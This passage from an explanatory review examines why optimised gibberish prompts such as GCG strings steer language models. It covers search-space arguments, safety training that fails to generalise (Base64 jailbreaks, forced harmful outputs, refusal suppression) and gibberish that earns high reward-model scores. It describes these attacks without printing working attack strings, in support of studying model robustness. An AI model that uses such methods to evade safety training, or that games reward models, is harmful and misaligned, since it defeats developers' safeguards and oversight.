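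Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can steer a single attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, and its output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from the tokens it draws on. The proof splits this average into a part from the fixed text and a part from the prompt. The prompt can offset the fixed text's effect by an amount at most proportional to the number of tokens in the prompt, with a factor that depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the embeddings. If the fixed text moves the output further than that from the desired one, the prompt can't correct it. The bound is the same whether or not the prompt forms a sentence. It covers only one layer, though, and a full model stacks many of them with other operations in between.

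Soatto and colleagues reach a different conclusion by allowing only meaningful sentences, which they define as text that someone could assemble from pieces found on the internet. They exclude gibberish because nobody can predict what a model will do with input so unlike its training data. They conclude that a user with suitable prompts can steer a chatbot to any meaning, under assumptions they consider reasonable for a well-trained one.

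If Soatto and colleagues are right, requiring fluency does not limit what a prompt can achieve, as long as the goal is a meaning and not an exact wording. This would fit the dialogue experiments by He and Glass, where fluency mattered much less under the looser scoring rule. But the conclusion depends on the postulate that nearly every meaning has some meaningful prompt leading to it. They argue for this postulate but do not measure it, and safety training is meant to make it false for certain meanings.

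### Getting from one fluent string to another

A fluency requirement also limits how a search can move. GCG changes one token at a time, and most such changes break a sentence. To turn "She is tired" into "They are tired", it has to pass through either "They is tired" or "She are tired". Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces cause the same problem, because changing one piece usually leaves a non-word.

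A 20-token prompt has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. At perplexity 60, about 60 tokens are plausible at each position given the words before it, so at most about 1,200 swaps keep the text fluent. The true number is lower because the new token must also fit the words after it. GCG draws its swaps from a shortlist for each position, which leaves even fewer fluent options. If each shortlist holds 128 tokens, as Bhargava and colleagues' did, and the ranking ignores fluency, all 20 shortlists together would contain about five fluent swaps.

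A fluent prompt therefore has few fluent neighbours one swap away. A search that accepts only fluent text stops when none of them scores better, even if a much better sentence is two swaps away. A search that merely penalises unlikely text can pass through it to reach that sentence, but its score gets worse on the way. Without either restriction, a search can turn any 20-token prompt into any other in at most 20 swaps.

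This problem would slow a search even if the best prompt were fluent, so it is separate from the inequality between the two optima. It helps explain why GCG still produced gibberish from random starts in *BayesPrompt*.

Some methods avoid having to move between islands of fluent text by writing the prompt from left to right. The search takes likely next tokens from a language model, adds one, and scores the result. A beam search extends several partial prompts at once, each in several ways, and keeps the best few. Every partial prompt reads like the start of a normal text, so the search never has to pass through broken sentences. It also takes little compute, since a 50-token prompt needs about 30,000 evaluations with ten partial prompts and 60 continuations of each.

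The drawback is that the search must choose the early words before the later ones and can't go back to change them. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, BEAST, which builds its prompts this way, did worse on average than the filtered version of GCG, though GCG's strings did not have to read like English.

Bhargava and colleagues compared GCG with another method that also didn't require fluent prompts. The other method built the prompt backwards from the passage, testing the entire vocabulary for each new token. It generally did better than GCG for prompts of up to three tokens and worse for longer ones. GCG's ability to revise earlier choices thus seems to matter more as prompts get longer.

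Fluent searches need longer prompts to have as many options as unconstrained ones, but swapping tokens breaks the grammar, and building the prompt from left to right prevents the search from revising earlier tokens. Thompson and Sklar's search avoided part of this problem by using more flexible edits.

### Why more room is not enough

A GCG run of 1,000 rounds with 256 candidates per round scores 256,000 of about 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Restricting the search to fluent text leaves 4 × 10³⁵ strings of the same length, which is still far more than any search could try. Neither search runs out of strings, so the totals alone can't explain why the unrestricted search succeeds more often.

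Suppose a search picked strings blindly, and that fluent and unnatural strings were equally likely to work. If one string in 10⁴⁰ worked, there would be about 10⁵⁰ working strings, probably none of them fluent. Dropping the fluency requirement would then probably make a solution possible, but a blind search would still need around 10⁴⁰ attempts to find one. If one string in 100,000 worked, a blind search of 256,000 strings would usually succeed with or without the requirement. The extra room would not produce the gap researchers observe in either case.

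Real searches succeed because each round builds on the last. Choosing the best of 256 candidates provides at most 8 bits of information, since 2⁸ = 256. Singling out one sequence of 20 tokens takes 299 bits, so in principle 38 rounds would be enough if each provided the full 8 bits.

Dropping the rules of language helps the search only if the score reflects partial progress, so that a string halfway to a working one already makes the target somewhat more likely. A combination lock provides no such feedback, because a code with three correct digits out of four fails just like any other. If a model responded to all gibberish in the same way, its score would provide no feedback either, and the additional strings would be useless.

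Gradients help the search but aren't essential. The random search tested by Boreiko and colleagues did well without them, though its template helped. The search does need a score that changes fairly gradually as tokens change.

The mathematics of transformers doesn't guarantee such a score. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that for almost any setting of its weights, a GPT-style transformer can produce every output from some input. The inputs can be any lists of numbers, including ones that match no actual token, so the proof covers a search with unlimited room. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that even though such an input exists, finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

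*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for prompts made of real tokens, even deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete. This remains true when the task is a single question with a single answer. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle where the aim is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. It then constructs a transformer for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No known algorithm solves all such puzzles efficiently, so there is also no known efficient algorithm that always finds a suitable prompt.

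The proof shows that a search can have an enormous number of prompts available and no practical way to find the one that works. It concerns transformers built specifically for the proof, so it doesn't show that Llama 2 is hard to search. GCG's success is therefore evidence about trained models in particular. Their responses to gibberish vary in a way that a search can follow, and the number of available prompts doesn't explain why.

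### What the explanation predicts

The number of options depends on the size of the vocabulary, the length of the prompt and the perplexity of ordinary text, not on the number of parameters. So if this explanation is right, making a model larger will not in itself remove the gap.

Fort provides some support. In five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, an attacker who controlled embeddings needed between 15 and 25 bits of input for each bit of output, and this ratio did not rise or fall steadily with model size. In three other small models, the attacker needed between 27 and 49 bits. All eight models are far smaller than current frontier models, and Fort expects that adversarial training would change the ratio.

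A better model could increase the number of fluent tokens needed to match a free sequence. If its perplexity on ordinary text fell from 60 to 20, fluent text would carry only 4.3 bits per token, and matching 20 free tokens would take 69 fluent ones instead of 51. This applies only where fluency is measured by the model's own perplexity, because a human reader's standard would stay the same.

Larger models may also narrow the gap by responding better to ordinary requests. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen models to write text at a given level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Control improved steadily from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random levels. This improvement is consistent with the inequality, which allows the gap to be zero.

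A larger vocabulary should widen the gap. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens adds two bits per freely chosen token, or 40 bits over a 20-token prompt. Part of this difference is offset because tokens in a larger vocabulary tend to cover more text, so each token of fluent text also carries more information.

Evidence from Boreiko and colleagues suggests that more room is not the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama 2, yet the bigram filter hindered the random search far less on Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 may have been too easy to attack for the filter to make much difference. But if vocabulary size does matter, other differences between the two models easily outweighed it.

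Longer prompts should help fluent text catch up if the search can use the extra length. Thompson and Sklar got better results with longer fluent prompts, which is consistent with this. Wenliang and colleagues suspect that short prompts have often looked best in experiments because searches tried too small a share of the longer ones. In one of their coin experiments, where they could check every prompt, the best prompt never got shorter as they raised the length limit.

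Very long prompts may even help an attacker who wants to force one fixed output. Yu and colleagues proved that when a prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will probably give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token, and that it takes this answer from the prompt. The same effect ruins a prompt meant to help with many questions.

If extra room explains the difference, a fairer comparison than the usual one at equal length would give the fluent search about 51 tokens for every 20 in the unconstrained search. It would also allow the fluent search to make edits that change a sentence while keeping it fluent. If fluent prompts still did worse, a lack of room could not be the main reason.

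## Does the weakness come from inputs that training never covered?

Having more strings to choose from helps a search only if a trained model responds to gibberish in ways the search can use. Models may do so because training never corrected those responses. People seldom write gibberish, so little of it reaches the training data. The attack strings that Boreiko and colleagues found against Llama 2 relied heavily on bigrams absent from a trillion tokens of text.

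Gaps in training could explain the weakness in two ways. Pretraining may leave a model's behaviour on gibberish undetermined, so almost anything could follow a nonsense prompt. Alternatively, pretraining may be broad enough for the model to handle strange inputs, but safety training too narrow for it to keep refusing. Both explanations may be true, but they cover different cases and call for different remedies.

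### What pretraining leaves open

A language model's training loss is an average over the contexts in its training data. If p(c) is the probability that context c occurs, then

average loss = sum over all contexts c of p(c) × (average loss on the token that follows c)

The model makes a prediction after any context, but a context c that never occurs in training has p(c) = 0, so its term in the loss is zero whatever the model predicts.

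Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied such gaps with a toy language. Each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The prompt "abaa" can't occur, because an a follows a b, but a model could still add two b's to make the counts match. A small transformer trained on the language did this kind of matching for 43.7% of impossible prompts, on average over 20 training runs. Before training it never did. The researchers gave two other models extra training on impossible prompts, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same loss on the language itself but differed widely in how often they made the counts match on impossible prompts.

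Ordinary data therefore did not determine the behaviour. The first model extended a pattern from its data rather than behaving at random, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to built-in tendencies of the network and the training method. They also consider prompts that are very rare but not impossible, which is closer to the real situation. They prove that, for one family of long prompts, a model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still respond wrongly.

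Real language models show a similar weakness when they estimate how likely a sentence is. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, took eight-word sentences and swapped words until the probability fell under one model but not under another. They asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. On random pairs of genuine sentences, nine models, ranging from a bigram table to GPT-2, predicted people's choices about equally well. When people chose between an altered sentence and its original, they usually picked the original, even though one model rated the altered sentence at least as likely. All nine models did worse than chance on these pairs.

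In one comparison of two altered sentences, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" about 40 billion times as probable as "You can reach his stories on an instant", if the published logarithms are natural ones. All ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence. The models judged ordinary text well but failed on text that a search had altered to be less ordinary, as one would expect if training data constrain a model's estimates only near ordinary text. But these models are small by current standards, and the test measured how they rate sentences, not how they reply to them.

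Behaviour that training leaves undetermined also need not be steerable. A model that answered all nonsense with the same apology would be just as consistent with pretraining. Chat models come fairly close to this on random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou report that these models typically reply that the question does not make sense.

### Mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named the claim about safety training "mismatched generalisation". Developers pretrain a model on far more varied data than they use for safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. An input that draws on such an ability can get a competent answer instead of a refusal.

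Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably contains few requests written in it. GPT-4 answered 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain English and 34% under an attack based on Base64. Claude v1.3 went from 0% to 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% under the same attack, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their diagnosis is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still treats that diagnosis as a hypothesis to test, by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

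Base64 text looks like nonsense but encodes the request in a form the model can read. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, the gibberish string accompanies a request in plain English, and safety training has covered plain requests. Mismatched generalisation can explain this attack only if the string changes how the model treats the request. Unusual ways of splitting a request into tokens can also evade safety training, and they are closer to Base64 because the model can still recover the request from the tokens.

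Mismatched generalisation accounts for missing refusals, so it can't explain why unnatural strings also make models produce harmless sentences. Cherepanova and Zou used a string of code fragments and word pieces to make Vicuna produce "Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward." Chatbots aren't trained to withhold sentences like that, so no safeguard failed, and something else must explain why the string worked.

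### Harmful and harmless targets

If safety training still worked on gibberish prompts, harmful sentences should be harder to force than harmless ones. Cherepanova and Zou tested this with 800 target sentences, 200 each from the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first lines of corporate emails, and a standard collection of harmful strings. For each target and model, GCG searched for a 20-token prompt that made the model reproduce the sentence exactly.

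| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful strings were the easiest targets on all four models, ahead of Wikipedia text by 6 to 15 percentage points. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not extend to off-distribution prompts.

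The harmful strings may have been easy for another reason. They and the Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable of the four sets, with the lowest average perplexity under the models. Headlines and emails had higher perplexity and lower success rates. The ranking might therefore look much the same without any gap in safety training. Four averages are too few to tell, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear link between perplexity and success among individual sentences. A better test would pair each harmful sentence with a harmless one of equal length and perplexity.

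Other results do suggest that predictability matters. When the targets were strings of random tokens, the success rate fell below 3%. Longer targets were also harder. On targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with Llama 2 7B, but on targets of more than 22 tokens it succeeded less than 20% of the time with Vicuna and less than 10% with Llama. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, since each later token also depends on what the model has already written. If so, a predictable sentence is easy to elicit because the model will finish it once the search has forced the opening.

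In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for the shortest prompt that would make Pythia models output a given text exactly. They ran GCG repeatedly, shortening the prompt after each success and lengthening it after each failure. For almost half of a set of famous quotations, they found a prompt shorter than the quotation that made Pythia-1.4B reproduce it. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random strings or for news sentences published after the models were trained.

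These results are evidence against a simple version of the claim about pretraining. Whatever the prompt, the model tends to produce text like its training data, and the search succeeds more easily when its target is such text. If the model's behaviour after gibberish were truly arbitrary, a famous quotation should be no easier to force than a random string.

Random strings are hard to elicit, but the work on compression notes that GCG can do it when the prompt is long enough. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), a prompt with 256 optimised tokens made a model output a specific 15-digit number. The failure rate of over 97% on random targets therefore partly reflects the 20-token limit. Extra length also helped with ordinary targets. On Llama 2 7B, using 30 tokens instead of 20 raised success from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.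 The extra room in a longer prompt predicts this improvement, but lack of training coverage alone does not, since gibberish of either length is foreign to the training data.

### Gibberish against a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou also compared their gibberish with the instruction "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. They measured the average loss per target token, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the target.

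| Model | Prompt | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gibberish | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain request | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | Gibberish | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 13B | Plain request | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 2.19 |
| Vicuna-7B | Gibberish | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B | Plain request | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
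| Vicuna-13B | Gibberish | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Vicuna-13B | Plain request | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Gibberish had a lower loss than the plain request on Llama 2 but a higher loss on Vicuna, except for harmful strings on Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter model. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna follows the instruction better because its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared.

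Llama 2's lower loss under gibberish doesn't show that gibberish conveys the content of a sentence better than English does. The loss treats the target as the first words of the reply, but Llama 2 often begins with a pleasantry. Schwarzschild and colleagues print one reply that opens "Sure! Here's a famous quote". A model that begins this way gives the target's first word a low probability, even if it then repeats the whole sentence. The search also optimised the gibberish prompts for this exact loss, whereas nobody tuned the plain request.

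The table is also relevant to the problem of predictability, though Cherepanova and Zou do not use it for this. Under the plain request, harmful strings had the highest loss of the four sets on both Llama 2 models and the second highest on both Vicuna models. Under gibberish, they had the lowest loss on all four models. The strings were the same in both conditions, so their predictability alone can't explain the change in ranking. A likely reason is that the models tended to refuse to repeat harmful text when asked in English, but not when prompted with gibberish.

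This is better evidence for mismatched generalisation than the raw success rates, but it isn't conclusive. Cherepanova and Zou say they compared plain requests with successful gibberish prompts, so the comparison may leave out the harmful targets that were hardest to force. Some harmful strings might also be hard for the models to repeat for reasons other than safety training, such as odd punctuation.

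### Random strings as a control

The main objection to attributing the weakness to untrained inputs is that random strings are also outside the training distribution. Gibberish that makes Llama 2 output a chosen sentence has about the same perplexity under the model as random tokens, but random tokens don't produce that sentence.

The model also processes random strings and working gibberish differently. Cherepanova and Zou recorded Llama 2's internal state at the last token of each prompt, a long list of numbers that reflects everything before it, and plotted the states in two dimensions. Natural prompts, random strings and working gibberish formed separate clusters. Prompts from the older AutoPrompt search fell in the same cluster as those from GCG, so the separation isn't specific to GCG. In Vicuna, the working gibberish lay between the natural and random clusters. Such plots distort distances,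 so they show that the groups differ but not by how much.

Removing or replacing one token stopped over 70% of working gibberish prompts from producing their target, and changing two or more stopped over 90%. Reordering at least four tokens stopped over 95%. With Llama 2, deleting the punctuation stopped 97%. A gibberish prompt with one token changed is still just as unlike the training data, so its unfamiliarity can't be what made it work.

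An experiment on reward models offers a cleaner control. A reward model scores replies, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, passed a language model's output through a fixed table that replaced each token with another, so that even fluent writing came out as nonsense. They then trained the language model to earn high scores for this nonsense, using two different kinds of table. On a top-ranked reward model built on Llama 3.1, the results were as follows:

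| Reply | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish after training, first table | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish after training, second table | 43.8 | 100% |

With the second table, gibberish from before the training beat GPT-5's answer only 1.1% of the time. Results were similar for a reward model built on Qwen, where random tokens won 1% of the time and gibberish after training won 93–98% of the time.

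Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high scores are not a trivial off-distribution effect. Their control rules out that a reward model overrates all unfamiliar text, but training on readable answers may still have failed to correct the high scores of a few kinds of gibberish. If so, the lack of training on gibberish allows such strings to exist, but a search has to find them, and something else about the model must explain why those particular strings work.

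Random text has more effect on refusals than on exact outputs. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* that random noise, with no search, raised compliance with harmful requests by up to about 11–21 percentage points over 25 tries on several safety-trained models. Avoiding a refusal is much easier than producing one exact sentence, because many different replies would qualify.

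Even so, random text doesn't simply switch refusal off. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tracked an internal signal that accompanies refusal in a small Qwen chat model. Adding random text to 128 harmful requests left the signal high, while adding an optimised string of the same length lowered it to about the level for harmless requests. The paper tested only one optimised string on one model, but the result fits with safeguards that usually withstand random text and occasionally fail.

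Gaps in training explain why safeguards are missing for some inputs better than they explain how a string can precisely control a model's output. A safeguard can fail just because training never extended it to a certain kind of input, but a string can only make the model output one chosen sentence if the model responds to it in a specific way.

Readable text can also steer a model. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. A language model wrote instructions about tone, persona or ritual, a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, and the search kept and rewrote those that gave the best accuracy. On Qwen3.5-27B, the chosen instructions averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts that another program had tuned to each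 benchmark. On three smaller models, they scored slightly below the best alternative.

The same method could make models favour the first answer option or produce even numbers, often more reliably than a direct command. The prompts that favoured the first option weren't entirely irrelevant, despite their name, because they drew on themes of coming first. A ritual followed by a maths problem may also be rare in training data. Still, each prompt is readable English, so text doesn't have to be strange at the token level to steer a model.

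### What wider coverage could achieve

If missing coverage is the cause, training on odd inputs should narrow the gap between unnatural and fluent sequences. But there are too many possible strings for training to cover them one by one. Even if a trillion-token corpus were all gibberish, it would contain at most 10¹² different 20-token strings, or one in 10⁷⁸ of the 10⁹⁰ possible. If one string in 100,000 can steer the model, and training stops all but a billionth of those from doing so, 10⁷⁶ would still work.

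Any gain must therefore come from the model learning a response that generalises to strings absent from training, such as asking what the user means. Chat models already do this for most random strings, but a search looks for the exceptions. Training could also make the model's responses to gibberish so uniform that a search has no signal to guide it, even if many strings that steer the model remained.

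Some evidence suggests that training on ordinary text also changes how a model responds to gibberish. Cherepanova and Zou tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuning was meant to change answers to normal questions, but it also made gibberish prompts less effective. Prompts found with GCG made the original model produce 66% of 60 sentences about the books, and the fine-tuned model 36%. The fine-tuning also made the model assign lower probability to those sentences, which may explain the whole drop.

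The test measures forgetting only roughly, because some of the sentences are false, such as one in which Hermione has a white cat named Snowy. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a smaller effect when they optimised strings only to make the model answer agreeably, with no information about the correct answer. With these strings, the original model gave 57% of the correct responses about Harry Potter, and the altered model gave 50%. Unlearning, like safety training, seems to suppress text more effectively for the prompts it covers than for others.

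Safety training against one kind of attack may not protect against another. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to do so, and it even refused a harmless request framed the same way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other attacks succeeded against it. Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models and more data won't fix mismatched generalisation and may make it worse. For example, GPT-4's ability to read Base64 gave it a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo largely lacked. They think safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model's other abilities.

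The claims about pretraining and safety training predict different results if training covers more kinds of input. Suppose developers extend safety training to gibberish, as adversarial training does with attack strings, and the model learns to refuse harmful content whatever the prompt looks like. It should then be harder to force the model to produce harmful sentences than harmless ones of equal length and predictability, while the success rate on harmless sentences should stay about the same. If the model instead learns a general response to nonsense, both kinds of sentence should become harder to force.

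## Do the sequences carry signals that models really use?

Gaps in training don't explain why some strings have precise effects. Those strings could contain cues that the model learned from ordinary text but that people don't recognise. This idea comes from research on images.

### Useful but fragile patterns in images

An image classifier may label a photo of a dog as a cat after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such changes alter real evidence of what the photo shows. Photos of cats may share faint patterns that people never notice, and a network trained only to get labels right will use any pattern that helps.

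They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it averages zero over the data. If the two possible labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful when this still holds after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a pattern that points to the right label on 60% of images and the wrong one on 40% scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If a tiny change can reverse the pattern in any image, its score under attack falls to −1.

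To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photo of a dog, for example, chose another class, such as cat, and changed the pixels slightly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat. They then stored the photo with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels.

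They picked the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as every dog becoming a cat. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photos for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and for a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
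| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the most convincing result, although its accuracy is the lowest. A classifier that had learned from the visible objects would call every dog a cat and get every test photo wrong. The classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so the pixel changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photos of the assigned class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a small part of the accuracy with random labels could come from pixel changes that slightly strengthened visible traits of the new class.

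The same idea explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered photos made with a sixth network. Attacks on the sixth network more often fooled the designs that learned more from those photos.

Some attacks exploit patterns that are useful but fragile. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several groups who doubted the original result ended up replicating and extending it. But not every attack works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's pixel changes, which don't transfer between networks, and a new classifier learns nothing from them.

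### From pixels to tokens

The image experiment depends on changes that nobody can see, but every token swap is visible. The definition of a non-robust feature requires a set of permitted changes, and there is no obvious set for text. Even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning, as when "not guilty" becomes "guilty". A more sensible set would contain the changes that preserve the meaning for a human reader, but that is much harder to specify than a limit on pixel values.

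Many searches also replace the whole prompt, which leaves no original content to compare against. If a string of odd tokens makes a model talk about soil, the cause could be a hidden signal or simply the word "soil" somewhere in the string. This ambiguity doesn't arise with an altered photo that still shows a dog. If the classifier answers "cat", something other than the visible content must have caused it.

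A closer counterpart to the image experiment would add a short nonsense sequence to each film review to change a classifier's answer, then relabel the review with that wrong answer. It would then train a new classifier on these reviews and test it on unaltered ones. If the new classifier did better than chance, the nonsense must have contained patterns that occur in real reviews.

Unnatural strings could have an advantage even when they use familiar cues, because a search can pack in more cues than grammar allows. Suppose a word appears in 2% of positive film reviews and 1% of negative ones, so its presence doubles the odds that a review is positive. If a classifier treats words as independent evidence, ten such words multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A fluent ten-word sentence also needs words like "the" and "was", so it may have room for only three such cues, which multiply the odds by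 8. Real models don't treat words as independent, but this example resembles the coin experiment by Wenliang and colleagues, where the best prompt consisted entirely of the more informative symbol.

Allowing unnatural strings gives a search more candidates, and some of them contain more evidence for the target per token than any sentence does. The search also gets useful feedback, because each cue it adds makes the target somewhat more likely.

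### Garbled prompts that replace readable ones

Melamed and colleagues ran the search behind the garbled prompt about stars for 100 instructions. When the search started from GPT-4's plain-language proposal, in 92% of cases its result matched the effect of the original instruction better than the proposal did. This is a weak test, because the search began with the proposal and optimised the same measure used to compare them. A search that started from arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4's proposal 54% of the time, so even without readable text to build on, it found strings about as good as GPT-4's prompts by this measure.

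Favoring fluency again weakened the search, which did better without a fluency penalty on 70% of prompts. But removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, leaving only those found in a body of English text, made no significant difference, so the strings don't need exotic symbols. This result also fits the explanation based on room, because halving a vocabulary removes only one bit of choice per token.

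The strings' transfer to another model is the main reason to think that they contain shared signals. The 100 strings received 71 top marks on Vicuna, the model used in the search, and did no worse on Gemini Pro. If they had worked only because of quirks in Vicuna's weights, they should have done much worse on a model from another company.

However, the strings in the transfer test all came from searches that started with readable prompts, and some still contain the key words. For the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". "Aerate soil" is intact, "ways" has only gained an ending, and "két" is Hungarian for "two". "Két" may be an ordinary word to a model trained on many languages, even if it looks like noise to a reader who doesn't know Hungarian. Gemini Pro could answer such a prompt by working out what it means, as a person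 might with a badly typed question.

The remaining fragments still matter, since replacing a single token usually affected Vicuna more in a garbled prompt than in a readable one. But a string's effect can depend on an odd fragment that isn't a cue from ordinary text, so this result doesn't decide between the explanations.

### Strings that models can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched directly for strings that keep the meaning of a text. Given a natural text S and a request t to turn a string into natural language, they looked for the string x that maximises

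sum over models and requests of log P(S | x, t)

The sum covered Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, so a string had to work for both. Each search started from the words of S in random order with exclamation marks inserted, then replaced tokens as GCG does. Models could often reverse the process, recovering the exact original text for 56% of strings in one dataset and 66% in another.

A model might answer questions from memory without reading the garbled text, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 invent facts about companies and people that don't exist. They made 100 short contexts and asked about each in plain English. They also took 100 easy arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, and garbled everything except the question. The table shows average accuracy for five models not used in the search, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o.

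| Context | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unnatural string | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy on invented facts by 44 percentage points, and the search recovered 26 of them, or about 59%. On arithmetic, it recovered 27 of 61 points, or about 44%. Both kinds of garbled context began with the same words, so the difference must come from what the search changed. This control makes the result stronger evidence than transfer alone. The changes also helped models that the search never used, so the new tokens or their positions must convey information that different models use in similar ways.

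It still doesn't show that the signals are ones people can't perceive. In one problem, Carly "collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The unnatural version adds scraps of code and unrelated words such as "dinner", but it keeps "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and all three numbers. A patient person might be able to recover the problem from these. People would have to be tested on the same strings to determine how much of the meaning only models can recover.

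Duan and colleagues tried to rule out keywords as the explanation with another comparison. They kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens that most influenced a model's output and deleted the rest. Even with 70% kept, four models solved 12–25% of the arithmetic problems, against 41–75% with the unnatural strings. But the comparison is unfair because, in the example they print, the 70% version omits the number 14, so nobody could solve the problem from it. A better control would keep every number and name and remove only the words that connect them.

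The researchers also started the search without the original words and barred it from using them, and performance got much worse. So the strings depend heavily on words left over from the original text. GCG is a limited search, and a better one might find other ways to encode the same content, but these experiments don't show that any exist.

Base models, which have had only pretraining, also answered some of the garbled arithmetic problems, so the effect doesn't require safety training or chat training. Given eight worked examples in ordinary English, Mistral-7B solved 38% of the garbled problems and 71% of the natural versions, while Llama 3 8B solved 42% and 87%. This fits the idea that models learn to read damaged text during pretraining, perhaps because web pages contain typing errors, broken formatting and mixed languages.

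### Learning from unnatural instructions

Ilyas and colleagues supported their claim by training new classifiers on altered images. Duan and colleagues ran a similar test with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions so that the search could handle them, then replaced each instruction with an unnatural version, kept the normal answer, and trained three base models on the result.

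In head-to-head comparisons, a judge preferred these models to ones trained on the natural instructions 47–52% of the time, nearly a tie. The researchers also trained models with random tokens in place of the instructions, and on answers with no instructions. The next table gives average scores on MixEval, which combines questions from many existing tests.

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
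|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

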